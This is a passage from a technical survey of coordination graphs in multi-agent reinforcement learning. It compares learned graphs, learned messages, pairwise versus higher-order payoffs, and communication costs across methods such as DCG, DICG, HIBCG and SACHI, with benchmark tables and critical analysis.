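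The clearest check of learned edges comes from a one-step game in the SOP-CG study. The game divides 21 agents into seven groups of three at random. An agent that chooses action B receives a penalty of 0.5, and the team receives a reward of 2.5 if all three members of a group choose it. In each game, only one group can do so. A tree can include at most two edges within each group, or 14 in total. The number of edges within groups rose to 14 during training, and the reward reached its optimum at the same time. A tree chosen uniformly at random would have about two such edges.

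This is good evidence that SOP-CG can find the right partners, but the game makes them easy to recognise. Each agent observes its group number, so the payoff network only has to learn that matching numbers matter. SOP-CG also earned the optimal reward with fewer groups, while DCG's reward was low with five or more groups because max-sum increasingly failed to find the best joint action.

The other evidence is mostly individual examples. In *Sensor*, Wang and colleagues show a graph whose edges all involve sensors near the targets. In *Tag*, SOP-CG's agents first formed three groups, one for each opponent. Later, most of them connected to the only agent that could see two opponents at once. Those edges were useful because of what that agent could see, so an edge in a learned graph does not always mean that two agents' actions depend on each other.

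The true graph is also harder to determine in tasks with many steps, because the optimal Q-function can require a payoff between two agents that share no reward, as in the example of the two requests. Comparing learned edges with the reward structure would then count a useful edge as a mistake. One-step games avoid this problem. Castellini and colleagues use them to compare random groups of agents, all groups of a given size and, where one exists, the true grouping. They measure the error in the learned value of every joint action and whether those values rank the joint actions correctly. Applying these measures to learned graphs would help separate the effect of a wrong edge from that of an inaccurate payoff or a failed maximisation.

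## What changes when the messages themselves are learned?

A max-plus message is a table of values that the sender computes by a fixed rule. Agents can also exchange learned messages, which are vectors produced by a neural network. Their meaning comes only from training, which adjusts the networks of senders and receivers together, so agents learn to send whatever helps the team earn more reward. A learned message can carry what an agent has seen, but nothing guarantees that the agents will use it to find the best joint action.

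### One round of each kind

In the chain of agents 4–2–1–3, agent 4 sends agent 2 the max-plus message (3, 2). The message lists the most that agent 4 can contribute for each of agent 2's two actions.

In a graph neural network on the same chain, each agent starts with a vector that summarises its observations. Suppose these are (4, 1) for agent 2, (2, 0) for agent 1 and (1, 3) for agent 4. Agents 1 and 4 send their vectors to agent 2, which takes a weighted average, with 0.5 on its own vector and 0.25 on each of the others, and gets (2.75, 1.25). A learned layer turns this into agent 2's new vector, which agent 2 can send in the next round or use to choose an action. The number 2.75 is not the value of any action, and after a different training run the same position in the vector could stand for something else.

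| | Max-plus | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Message | One value for each of the receiver's actions | A vector with no fixed meaning |
| Main operation | Maximise over the sender's actions | Multiply by learned weights and add |
| What training changes | Utilities and payoffs | The messages and how agents use them |
| Choice of action | Highest sum of utility and messages | Output of a network that reads the mixed vector |
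| Guarantee | Best joint action on trees, for the given payoffs | None |

Deep coordination graphs use both kinds, with learned summaries for computing the payoffs and max-plus messages for choosing the actions.

Many papers use the term "coordination graph" for communication graphs as well as for graphs whose edges carry payoffs. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that its graph is not a coordination graph in the standard sense, because its edges carry no payoffs. *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a graph that specifies which agents exchange information. Both are communication graphs, so removing an edge takes away a source of information. In a standard coordination graph, it would remove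 part of the team's value function.

### From broadcasts to graphs

Two methods from 2016 started this line of work. In Foerster and colleagues' DIAL, agents send one another real numbers during training. The error in the receiver's Q-values passes back through the message to the sender's network, so the sender learns which messages help the receiver. After training, the agents send discrete symbols. In CommNet, each agent receives the average of the other agents' vectors. This average has the same length for any number of agents, but the receiver can't tell which agent contributed what.

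TarMAC (2019) uses attention to let receivers favour some senders over others. Each sender attaches a short vector to its message, each receiver compares that vector with one of its own, and the closeness of the match determines the message's weight. Graph convolutional reinforcement learning (2020) also uses attention, but only between neighbours on a graph. It repeats the exchange so information can travel through intermediate agents. As Li and colleagues point out, its designers still had to build the graph by hand.

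### Deep implicit coordination graphs

The deep implicit coordination graph (DICG) of Li and colleagues replaces the hand-made graph with attention between all pairs of agents. A shared network first turns each agent's observation into a vector. A learned formula then gives each pair of agents a score *s*, and the weight that agent *i* puts on agent *j* is

μᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢₖ)

The sum runs over all agents *k*, including *i* itself. If agent 1's scores for agents 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 0, its weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights are soft edges that are never exactly zero, so the graph always connects all the agents, and training can adjust the weights gradually.

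The agents then mix their vectors by graph convolution:

H′ = σ(M H C)

Each row of H is one agent's vector, M contains the weights μᵢⱼ, C is a learned matrix, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The agents repeat this step a few times with the same M, then add their original vectors back in so they keep their own information.

DICG uses an actor-critic method, which trains an actor network to give the probability of each action and a critic network to estimate how much reward the team can expect. Actions that lead to more reward than the critic predicted become more likely. One version of DICG puts the mixing in the actor, so the agents need one another's vectors whenever they act. The other puts it in the critic, which is used only during training, so after training each agent acts on its own observations and sends no messages. In both versions, each agent chooses its own action without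 joint maximisation.

### Does the network have to learn the maximisation?

The main objection to this design is that it has no joint maximisation. In Böhmer and colleagues' method, agents only have to learn accurate payoffs, because max-plus uses those payoffs to choose a joint action. Agents with purely learned messages must also learn, from rewards alone, how to turn shared information into coordinated actions.

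A neural network can in principle compute a maximum, because the larger of *x* and *y* equals *y* + max(*x* − *y*, 0), and taking the maximum of a number and zero is a standard neural network operation. But DICG would have difficulty imitating max-plus step by step, because each DICG agent sends the same vector to everyone, scaled by different weights, whereas a max-plus message differs for each receiver and leaves out what that receiver sent. Learned messages do, however, avoid the double counting that causes errors in max-plus on cycles, and they do not restrict the team's value to a sum over pairs.

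Li and colleagues tested DICG on a hunting task similar to the one Böhmer and colleagues used. When lone capture attempts were penalized, only DICG learned the task quickly and reliably. Agents trained by the same method without DICG learned more slowly and settled on a worse policy. A network that received all the observations concatenated failed under any penalty, so access to all the observations was not enough. The larger the penalty, the more weight DICG's agents put on distant teammates.

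The table shows win rates on three StarCraft maps and success rates in a traffic task, where cars on fixed routes see only one cell around them and must avoid collisions. All figures are percentages.

| Method | *8m_vs_9m* | *3s_vs_5z* | *6h_vs_8z* | Traffic, easy | Traffic, medium | Traffic, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCG | 55 | 85 | 10 | – | – | – |
| QMIX | 60 | 95 | 5 | – | – | – |
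| CommNet | – | – | – | 93.0 | 54.3 | 50.2 |
| Same training, no DICG | 65 | 94 | 0 | 90.2 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| DICG in the actor | 72 | 96 | 9 | 98.1 | 80.5 | 22.8 |
| DICG in the critic | 87 | 99 | 0 | 95.6 | 90.8 | 82.2 |

DICG's wins over DCG on two of the three maps do not refute the objection, because the DCG figures come from earlier work with a different training method, and agents without DICG also beat DCG on those two maps. In the most successful version of DICG, the agents send no messages when they act. Its results show that mixing the agents' information improves the critic, but not whether agents can learn to coordinate through messages.

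The version that does act on learned messages had mixed results. It was the only actor-critic method to win any games on *6h_vs_8z*, but in the hard traffic task it did much worse than cars that never communicated, and CommNet also did worse than those cars. Li and colleagues note that their centralised methods struggle as the number of agents and the size of the observations grow. An agent that has not learned to interpret its messages may also act worse than one that never received them.

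Attention seems to help the critic. In the hard traffic task, giving all agents equal weights lowered the success rate from 82.2 to 72.0 per cent, and replacing the graph convolution with an ordinary network lowered it to 70.3 per cent. Both rates are close to the 69.4 per cent achieved without DICG.

### Learning the weights of max-sum

Another option is to keep the max-sum rule and learn only its settings. Deng and colleagues did this in 2022 with deep attentive belief propagation, a method for constraint optimisation problems. In ordinary max-sum, every incoming message counts equally and the designer picks one damping factor for all messages. Here, a recurrent network with attention sets a weight for each incoming message and a damping factor for each outgoing one, and can change both in every round. It can therefore give less weight to a message that has travelled around a cycle and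 mostly repeats the receiver's own numbers.

The method needs no solved examples. It replaces each discrete choice with probabilities so that the cost changes smoothly, then trains to lower the cost of the solutions that the messages produce. Each entry in a message still refers to one possible value of a variable, so the messages keep the meaning they have in max-sum. However, the costs in these problems are known. A team of reinforcement learners would have to learn its payoffs while training the network that sets the weights, and errors in the payoffs could lead to poor weights.

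### Messages within and between groups

With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs, and averaging over so many senders can obscure the few that matter. Duan, Lu and Xuan's group-aware coordination graph (GACG, 2024) addresses this by dividing the agents into groups. One network scores each pair of agents from their current observations, and another assigns agents to groups from their recent observations. GACG then samples all the edge strengths from a distribution in which edges within groups vary together. The agents exchange vectors on the resulting graph, and QMIX combines their utilities.

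The successor by Duan and colleagues, HIBCG, adds a cost for every edge. The cost comes from comparing the learned edge strengths with a prior, a distribution centred on zero that is wide for edges within a group and narrow for edges between groups. An edge of average strength μ adds

μ² / (2σ²)

to the cost, where σ is the width of the prior. With the widths used on the StarCraft map *MMM2*, 0.1 within groups and 0.01 between them, an edge of strength 0.1 costs 0.5 within a group and 50 between groups. An edge between groups therefore survives only if it greatly improves the team's value estimates. HIBCG also compresses each agent's message. By default, a central program builds the graph, and the agents then choose their own actions.

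Duan and colleagues compared HIBCG with six other methods in nine scenarios. The first six are StarCraft maps, where performance is measured by win rate in per cent. The last three are battles between large teams on a grid, where it is measured by reward.

| Scenario | HIBCG | GACG | QMIX | Best of the six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *3s5z* | 92.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 92.6 |
| *1c3s5z* | 91.2 | 89.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
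| *MMM2* | 81.4 | 48.8 | 38.6 | 77.4 |
| *25m* | 97.2 | 96.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| *protoss_8v8* | 44.8 | 35.8 | 32.8 | 43.3 |
| *terran_10v10* | 50.9 | 37.5 | 42.0 | 51.1 |
| Battle, 36 agents | 2.74 | 1.63 | 2.19 | 2.50 |
| Battle, 64 agents | 1.38 | −0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Battle, 100 agents | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.22 | 0.59 |

HIBCG came first in six of the nine scenarios, but in all six its lead over the best alternative is smaller than the spread between runs. Duan and colleagues nevertheless report that the differences they claim are statistically significant. Training in the two largest battles also stopped after two million steps, which favours methods that learn quickly. After another million steps, HIBCG's lead over QMIX shrank from 0.95 to 0.18 with 64 agents and from 1.05 to 0.40 with 100.

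Duan and colleagues also removed the messages from trained agents in the battles and in the last two StarCraft scenarios, and the scores stayed the same to two decimal places. The messages had stopped carrying information after the first 200,000 to 300,000 training steps. Duan and colleagues explain that each agent already saw enough on its own, and argue that the learned graph was still useful. But the graph can influence an agent's choice only through the messages the agent receives, so in five of the nine scenarios, including all three battles, the trained agents acted as if they had no graph. The graph may have helped them early in training, but the result for 100 agents is not evidence that the agents coordinated through learned messages.

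The evidence for the graph itself is strongest on *MMM2*, where three types of unit have different roles and the messages remained active. With the same prior width for all edges, the win rate fell from 81.4 to 54.2 per cent. With the two widths swapped, so that edges between groups were penalised less than edges within them, it fell to 51.1 per cent. On *25m*, where all 25 units are identical, the three versions had win rates between 94.5 and 97.2 per cent. Groups seem to help when they match real differences between agents. Even on *MMM2*, GACG with message compression alone reached 75.5 per cent, so most of the improvement over plain GACG did not require the new edge penalties.

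### SACHI and the effect of shared information

*SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) returns to a complete graph and focuses on how each receiver weighs its messages. Its agents also mix vectors by attention, but they recompute the weights in each of two rounds, so the messages an agent receives in the first round can affect whom it attends to in the second. Each agent then computes its own utilities, and QMIX combines them for training.

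They compared SACHI with twelve other methods on five tasks. *Reference*, *Speaker-Listener* and *Adversary* were also used in the previous section's test of language models. In *Crypto*, one agent sends another a message that an opponent must not be able to read. In this version of *Disperse*, each agent must occupy a different zone. The table shows the scores of six of the thirteen methods after two million steps, where higher is better.

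| Method | Reference | Crypto | Speaker-Listener | Adversary | Disperse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACHI | −25.4 | 48.0 | −17.2 | 85.0 | −0.37 |
| Graph convolutional RL | −42.0 | 48.0 | −17.8 | 83.5 | −0.39 |
| DICG | −35.0 | 13.4 | −22.5 | 36.5 | −0.36 |
| DCG | −27.3 | 50.0 | −21.2 | 40.4 | −1.16 |
| QTRAN | −39.3 | 46.1 | −34.3 | 79.8 | −4.55 |
| QMIX | −28.8 | −14.3 | −18.5 | 10.5 | −2.57 |

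SACHI was the only method to come first or close to first on every task. It used about 31,000 parameters, compared with 150,000 for graph convolutional reinforcement learning. Its lead over that method on *Speaker-Listener* and *Adversary* is within the margins of error, so SACHI clearly outperforms all the others only on *Reference*. Its advantage there is mostly that it learns faster, since the scores were close when Gupta and colleagues extended training to ten million steps (−22.2 for SACHI, −22.5 for DCG and −22.9 for DICG).

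Gupta and colleagues write that the agents need no explicit communication protocol when they act, because the exchange takes place inside the shared model. That works in a simulation on one computer, but separate robots would have to send one another their vectors at every step, because each robot's utilities depend on what its teammates have observed.

This also makes the comparison with QMIX hard to interpret, since QMIX's agents see only their own observations. SACHI's higher scores could come from better message passing or from the additional information. Additional information does not fully explain the results on *Adversary*, however. QTRAN's agents send no messages when acting and scored 79.8, while DICG and DCG, which both let agents use one another's observations in some form, scored about half as much.

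A test on *Reference* with networks of equal size gives a cleaner comparison. SACHI's attention scored about −26, a simpler form of attention −30, equal treatment of all neighbours −35, and a network without message passing −40. The first three all had access to the partner's observation, so the differences among them come from how the agents processed it, which shows that the form of the message matters. But *Reference* has only two agents, so the test can't show whether SACHI is good at choosing among many senders.

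With three rounds of messages instead of two, the score fell to about −40, as low as with no messages. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to oversmoothing, in which repeated averaging makes the agents' vectors so similar that they no longer reflect each agent's own situation. Extra rounds do not cause this problem in max-plus on a tree, because they leave correct messages unchanged.

### Choosing exactly two of five

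In Gupta and colleagues' action-graph policies, every action of every agent has its own node, so eight agents with six actions each have 48 nodes. Each node starts with a vector representing its action and its agent's observation. Attention mixes the vectors of all the nodes. Each agent then averages the resulting vectors for its own actions and uses this average and its observation to compute its Q-values. One round of attention compares 48 × 48 = 2,304 pairs of nodes, rather than the 8 × 8 = 64 pairs there would be with one node per agent.

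The argument for this design is that agents who choose independently cannot satisfy a condition on the whole team. Gupta and colleagues give the example of five drones, exactly two of which must climb to relay signals. If each drone climbs with probability *p*, the probability of success is

10 p² (1 − p)³

The best choice is *p* = 0.4, which gives 0.3456, so the drones fail almost two-thirds of the time.

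This calculation assumes that all five drones use the same probability. If drones 1 and 2 always climb and the others never do, the team succeeds every time without sending messages. The limit of 0.3456 applies only to agents that cannot tell themselves apart. An identity code, such as the one in DCG, lets them distinguish themselves.

The paper's formal proofs have similar gaps. One proof uses a game in which exactly one agent should act, and its ideal policy picks that agent at random each time. Independent agents can't reproduce the random choice, but they can earn the same reward by always letting agent 1 act. The proof also assumes that action-graph agents can base their summaries on a shared random choice. The paper's network computes the summaries from the observations, which never change in this game, so it has no source of shared randomness. In another proof, the reward depends on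 a state that no agent observes. Independent agents can earn at most half the maximum reward, but agents that pool their observations can do no better.

The summaries do provide information about what the other agents have seen. This matters in the game from the DCG comparison, where the two agents with the highest private numbers, out of six, must act. Fixed roles are of little use there, because any fixed pair holds the two highest numbers in only one game out of 15. In a second version of the game, the team receives an extra penalty if two agents with nearly equal numbers both act. Action-graph policies still succeeded about 96 per cent of the time, as in the first version, while the other methods did much worse than before. The paper's abstract reports success rates of 80 to 95 per cent for action-graph policies and 10 to 25 per cent for the other methods, which understates DCG's 45 per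 cent in the first version.

The other methods differed in the information they had. Independent learners, VDN and QMIX choose each agent's action from its own number alone, while DCG's payoffs use two agents' numbers at a time. Gupta and colleagues attribute DCG's higher score to random policies, small samples and central training. But they evaluated all methods without random actions, and DCG's access to more numbers is a simpler explanation. They do not state which version of DICG they used, and the version with mixing only in the critic would also choose each agent's action from one number.

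An agent that knows all six numbers only has to check whether its own is among the two highest. A fair test would therefore also give QMIX's agents all six numbers, but the paper doesn't include one. It does include a test without links between different agents' actions, where success fell to the level of independent agents. But removing the links also removed every agent's access to the others' numbers, so the test confirms that agents need to share information in this game but doesn't show that a node for every action works better than a node for every agent.

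Action-graph policies also had the highest final reward on six simulated tasks with movement and communication, including *Reference*, *Push* and *Speaker-Listener*. DCG is a more informative comparison on these tasks than QMIX, because its agents also use one another's observations. SACHI, which shares observations through one node per agent, would be the closest comparison, but it was not tested.

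## Are payoffs between pairs of agents enough?

A deep coordination graph cannot represent every value function, even with an edge between every pair of agents. The team can often still find the best joint action, because the graph can rank that action first without giving every joint action its exact value.

### Three agents and an odd number

Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if an odd number of them choose 1 and 0 otherwise. No sum of utilities and pairwise payoffs equals this reward.

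To prove this, we can add up the values of any such sum over the four joint actions with an odd number of 1s, and separately over the four with an even number. Each term in the sum doesn't depend on at least one agent's action. Switching that action turns an odd joint action into an even one without changing the term's value. Each term thus contributes the same amount to both totals, so the totals are equal. For the true reward, the totals are 4 and 0, so no such sum can equal it.

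A pairwise function can still match the reward on seven of the eight joint actions. Suppose each agent gets a utility of 1 for choosing 1, and each pair gets a payoff of −2 if both choose 1. The value is then 0 if nobody chooses 1, 1 if one agent does, 0 if two do and −3 if all three do. Only the last value differs from the reward, and a team that maximises this function still earns the full reward.

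However, learning may not find this function. If the agents try all eight joint actions equally often, the pairwise function with the smallest squared error assigns 0.5 to every joint action, so the agents have no reason to prefer one joint action over another.

### Exact values and correct rankings

In an appendix to their paper on action-graph policies, Gupta and colleagues prove the same limit for three or more agents, using a game that rewards an even number of 1s. One total in the proof should be 4 instead of −2, but the conclusion holds. The theorem concerns only exact values, and in this game, utilities that favour 0 for every agent still lead the team to an optimal joint action.

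The appendix also argues that agents with a suitable coordination graph would still choose their actions independently. This is true of agents that maximise only their own utilities, but DCG's agents also use the payoffs when they run max-plus.

*Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a second impossibility result, also about exact values. In the paper's two-step game, agent 1 first chooses A or B. A leads to a guaranteed reward of 7, and B leads to a second game, where the reward depends on how many of four agents choose B. The table shows the true rewards in the second game and the values that two methods learned.

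| Agents choosing B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| DCG | 1.32 | −0.89 | −0.77 | 1.41 | 5.89 |
| Non-linear coordination graph | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 8.02 |

If a pairwise function fitted these rewards exactly, its average over all ways of numbering the agents would fit them too. That average would depend only on how many agents and how many pairs choose each action, so it would be a quadratic function of the number of agents choosing B. The steps between successive values of a quadratic function change by a constant amount. Here the steps are −0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 7.7, so no pairwise function fits them exactly.

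In the second game, DCG correctly ranks "everyone chooses B" first but estimates its value as 5.89 instead of 8. As a result, agent 1 chooses A in the first step and the team earns 7. A correct ranking is enough for a single decision, but earlier decisions may depend on the value itself.

A pairwise function can avoid this mistake. A utility of 2 for each agent that chooses B gives values of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which rank the best joint action first and value it correctly. DCG missed this solution because the agents acted at random throughout training, so it had to fit all 16 joint actions equally well. Giving more weight to good joint actions, as Weighted QMIX does, might have prevented the mistake without a more expressive function.

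### What networks learned in one-shot games

Castellini and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy in their six-agent games. The section on deep coordination graphs describes some of these games. They compared utilities alone, payoff networks for groups of two or three agents, and one joint network with an output for every joint action.

In the table, the first number is the mean squared error of the learned values. The second is the reward the team loses by taking the joint action with the highest learned value. Both are averages over ten runs.

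| Game | Utilities only | All 15 pairs | All 20 groups of three | Joint network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion: split evenly | 0.62 / 1.7 | 0.09 / 0 | 0.09 / 0 | 0.00 / 0 |
| Platonia: exactly one acts | 2.22 / 6 | 1.69 / 6 | 1.69 / 6 | 0.00 / 0 |
| Climb: all take a risky action | 0.58 / 3 | 0.25 / 0 | 0.17 / 3 | 0.17 / 2.7 |
| Penalty: match without mixing | 2.18 / 3 | 1.29 / 6 | 0.54 / 3 | 1.60 / 0.9 |
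| Aloha: avoid interference | 4.78 / 6 | 0.91 / 0 | 0.07 / 0 | 1.13 / 0 |

More accurate values did not always lead to better choices. In the climb game, groups of three had a smaller error than pairs but missed the best joint action in every run. In the penalty game, the team earns 6 if everyone chooses the first action or everyone chooses the third, and 3 if everyone chooses the second. It loses 6 if some agents choose the first and all the others choose the third. Pairs had a smaller error than utilities alone but led to a joint action worth 0, while utilities alone led everyone to choose the safe second action, worth 3.

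In this version of Aloha, six islands are arranged in two rows of three. An island earns 2 for sending a message that gets through and loses 1 if the message interferes with a neighbour's. A middle island's reward depends on four islands' choices, including its own, so payoffs between pairs cannot represent it exactly. Pairwise payoffs ranked only 42 of the 64 joint actions correctly, but these included the two best. Payoffs for groups of three ranked all 64 correctly.

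Pairwise payoffs were fully accurate in a sixth game, where six firefighters each choose between two houses and see whether those houses are burning. Over all combinations of fires, pairwise payoffs found all 779 best joint actions, utilities alone found 700 on average, and the joint network found 656. The joint network can represent any reward, but it had to learn 8,192 separate values from 100,000 examples.

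The team may not need every possible group. Six random groups of three agents found 778 of the 779 best joint actions in the firefighting game, but only 13 of 20 in the dispersion game, and they never found the best one in the climb game.

### Payoffs for larger groups

With Kok and Vlassis's artificial agent, pairwise payoffs can represent the odd-number reward. The artificial agent has eight actions, one for each joint action of the three real agents, and its utility for each action is the team's reward for that joint action. It shares an edge with each real agent, and the payoff on that edge is 0 if its action agrees with the real agent's choice and −2 otherwise.

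Whatever the real agents choose, the artificial agent does best by agreeing with all of them, because disagreeing loses at least 2 and gains at most 1. The total then equals the true reward. This does not contradict the proof, because the total equals the reward only after maximising over the artificial agent's action, and a maximum of sums of pairwise payoffs need not itself be such a sum. The graph is a star, so max-plus finds the best joint action exactly.

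The conversion makes the problem larger. The artificial agent needs eight utilities and three payoff tables of 16 entries each, a total of 56 numbers to represent eight rewards. For a group of *g* agents with *k* actions each, the artificial agent has *k*ᵍ actions, and each of its *g* payoff tables has *k*ᵍ⁺¹ entries. With three agents and six actions each, the conversion needs 4,104 numbers, while a factor graph can store the joint payoff directly in 216.

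Direct storage also takes a lot of memory if every group of a given size has its own payoff function. The table shows the numbers for ten agents with six actions each.

| Group size | Groups | Payoffs to learn | Average samples per payoff in 1,000 random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 1,620 | 28 |
| 3 | 120 | 25,920 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 210 | 272,160 | 0.8 |

Sharing one network among all groups of the same size gives it more training examples, but does not reduce the computation needed for maximisation. With six actions per agent, computing one max-sum message from a group's payoff function requires checking 216 joint actions for a group of three and 1,296 for a group of four. However, max-sum is exact when three agents share a single payoff function, because the factor graph has no cycles. Three pairwise payoffs between the same agents form a cycle, so max-sum is no longer guaranteed to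 be exact.

In *Dynamic Deep Factor Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Duan and colleagues (2024) try to limit these drawbacks by learning which groups of agents need a payoff function. At every step, a graph network takes the agents' histories and outputs probabilities for possible groupings. The method samples a factor graph from these probabilities, computes its payoffs with payoff networks, and uses max-sum to choose the joint action. Each agent also has its own utility function, which makes the team's value less sensitive to changes in the graph. The graph network is trained much like a policy, so that groupings that lead to more reward become more likely.

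Each payoff uses DCG's low-rank form, extended to one factor per group member. At rank 4, three agents with six actions each need 72 outputs instead of 216. The odd-number reward needs only one product. If *sᵢ* is 1 when agent *i* chooses 0 and −1 when it chooses 1, the reward is

(1 − s₁s₂s₃) / 2

In the 2026 journal version, Shi and colleagues report that the method overcame limits of earlier value decompositions on StarCraft and on predator-prey tasks with interactions among larger groups. The predator-prey results are more relevant because the StarCraft benchmark's rewards are almost monotonic.

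### Passing pairwise payoffs through a network

Another way to go beyond a sum is to combine several pairwise functions. The function in the odd-number example was correct everywhere except at (1, 1, 1), where it gave −3. Swapping the roles of 0 and 1 for agents 2 and 3 gives a second function, which is correct everywhere except at (1, 0, 0). Neither function exceeds the true reward, and for every joint action at least one of them is correct, so the larger of the two values always equals the reward.

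Non-linear coordination graphs learn combinations of this kind. Kang and colleagues feed all the utilities and pairwise payoffs into a mixing network. Each hidden unit multiplies its input by a slope, which is 1 for positive inputs and a smaller number α for negative ones. Because the weights after the first layer cannot be negative, the output is the largest value that any setting of the slopes to 1 or α would give. Each setting produces a weighted sum of utilities and payoffs.

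Max-sum cannot maximise the whole network directly, but it can maximise each weighted sum. The exact method runs it once for every setting and keeps the best result. With *m* hidden units there are 2ᵐ settings, so three units need 8 runs and ten units need 1,024. A cheaper method searches through the settings:

1. Set all the slopes to 1 and use max-sum to find the best joint action for the resulting sum.
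2. Put this joint action into the network and check which slopes it produces.
3. If they match the assumed slopes, stop. Otherwise, run max-sum again with the new slopes.

The value never falls from one run to the next if max-sum is exact, but the search may stop at a local optimum. On the complete graphs that Kang and colleagues use, max-sum may not be exact. In their tests, the search found joint actions almost as good as those from the full enumeration and took 50 to 65 per cent less time.

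They report that non-linear graphs clearly outperformed DCG on the MACO coordination tasks, with five runs per method. Ten hidden units generally did at least as well as two, three or four. Choosing a joint action requires the mixing network's weights, which depend on the true state, so the agents can't discard this network after training as they can with QMIX.

### Hypergraphs and indirect links

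A hypergraph has edges that can connect any number of agents, but it removes the pairwise limit only if those edges carry payoffs. In *HYGMA* (Liu and Li, 2025), the edges carry learned messages instead. It uses spectral clustering to group agents with similar histories, and a neural network passes information within each group. Tao and colleagues classify HYGMA as a monotonic method, which means its value function cannot represent the odd-number reward, where each agent's better action depends on what the others choose.

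Deep meta coordination graphs (DMCG) also use messages to connect more than two agents. They combine the agents' observations before computing DCG's usual utilities and payoffs. Gupta and colleagues start with several base graphs, mix them using learned weights, and multiply the resulting matrices. If agent 1 influences agent 2 with weight 0.5 in one matrix, and agent 2 influences agent 3 with weight 0.4 in the next, their product contains an indirect link from agent 1 to agent 3 with weight 0.2.

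Indirect links let a payoff depend on a third agent's observations, but not on that agent's action. For any given observations, the value is still a sum over individual agents and pairs, so DMCG cannot represent the odd-number reward either.

It is also unclear what training does to the graphs. The base graphs all start as complete graphs, so at first any weighted average of them is the same complete graph. The published equations show how the weights are trained, but not how the base graphs become different. If they stay identical, the agents average their observations almost equally. A fair test would compare DMCG with a version of DCG whose agents receive this average.

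The table gives final scores and training times on four MACO tasks, with four runs per method. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Gather | Disperse | Pursuit | Hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMCG | 98%, 9 h | −1.4, 15 h | 4.6, 24 h | 99%, 30 h |
| DCG | 78%, 1.5 h | −2.0, 5 h | 4.4, 12 h | 98%, 14 h |
| Non-linear coordination graph | 99%, 6 h | −2.2, 4 h | 3, 7 h | 65%, 5 h |
| DICG | 97%, 2.5 h | −0.4, 1 h | 0.0, 8 h | 82%, 3 h |

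DMCG took two to six times as long as DCG to train and scored only slightly higher on *Pursuit* and *Hallway*. Its clearest advantage was on *Gather*, where it needed 180,000 episodes to reach its best performance, compared with 800,000 for DICG and a million for the non-linear graph. Sharing observations is especially useful there because only some agents know the right meeting place. Adding DMCG's message passing to QMIX also improved its results on this task, although QMIX has no pairwise payoffs. Doubling the size of DCG's payoff networks helped less than DMCG's message passing.

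The non-linear graph did worse than DCG on three of the four tasks, although it can represent interactions that DCG cannot. Kang and colleagues, however, found that it had a general advantage, and different settings may explain part of the disagreement. QPLEX also failed to learn values that it could represent. It therefore makes sense to try pairwise payoffs first and add a larger group where the task clearly depends on three or more simultaneous choices.

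## What must agents exchange when they act, and can it be reduced?

In a simulation on one computer, messages between agents are numbers in memory. Separate robots have to send those numbers over a network before every decision. They can send much less if they already have the same information, choose their actions one after another, or learn which messages matter.

### The traffic for one decision

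Suppose eight agents with 13 actions each use a deep coordination graph (DCG) with an edge between every pair, which makes 28 edges. Each round of max-plus sends a message in both directions along every edge, so five rounds take 280 messages. Each message contains 13 numbers, one for each of the receiver's actions, so the team sends 3,640 numbers to choose one joint action. The anytime version needs further messages to compare joint actions.

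Before max-plus starts, the agents also need the payoffs for each edge, which in DCG depend on the 64-number history summaries of the two agents it connects. If both agents compute these payoffs, each has to send the other its summary. This adds 3,584 numbers, almost as many as the agents send in the five rounds of max-plus.

| Exchange among eight agents | Messages | Numbers per message | Total numbers |
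|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, history summaries | 56 | 64 | 3,584 |
| Complete graph, five rounds of max-plus | 280 | 13 | 3,640 |
| Line, history summaries | 14 | 64 | 896 |
| Line, seven rounds of max-plus | 98 | 13 | 1,274 |
| Complete graph, one round of learned messages | 56 | 64 | 3,584 |
| Complete graph, two rounds of learned messages | 112 | 64 | 7,168 |
| VDN or QMIX | 0 | – | 0 |

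The line needs seven rounds because information has to travel along seven edges to get from one end to the other. If the agents take turns, passing messages along the line and back, 14 max-plus messages are enough. Learned messages need fewer rounds than max-plus, but they reduce the data sent only if the vectors are short.

### Two meanings of "decentralised"

Researchers disagree on whether methods that exchange messages are decentralised. Böhmer and colleagues use the word for agents that act only on their own observations, so they describe DCG as a method for centralised or distributed controllers. *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses it for agents that choose their own actions after receiving messages. Gupta and colleagues also describe action selection in their action-graph policies as decentralised, although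 the agents first pool information over a graph that covers the whole team.

Agents that are decentralised in the first sense need no communication network after training, so losing contact doesn't affect how they choose actions. In the second sense, no controller chooses for the team, but messages must arrive in time for each decision. Such a method can still need a central program for another step, such as deciding which agents should communicate.

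### Repeating the whole computation

If all the agents have the same observations, each can compute the joint action and carry out its own part. Guestrin and colleagues propose this as an alternative to negotiation, and assume that every agent knows the order of variable elimination in advance. The agents also need identical local functions and the same rule for breaking ties. With max-plus, they must use the same message schedule and stop after the same number of rounds, because the result can depend on both.

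This makes the 280 max-plus messages in the example unnecessary. Once every agent has sent its summary to all the others, each has all eight summaries and the same payoff network. Each agent can then compute every payoff and run max-plus internally, going through 9,464 pairs of actions per round. On a line, agents receive only their neighbours' summaries, so they still need to exchange max-plus messages.

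The weakness is that all the copies must have the same inputs. If one agent misses a summary, it may calculate a different joint action and carry out its part of a plan that no other agent is following.

### Choosing in sequence

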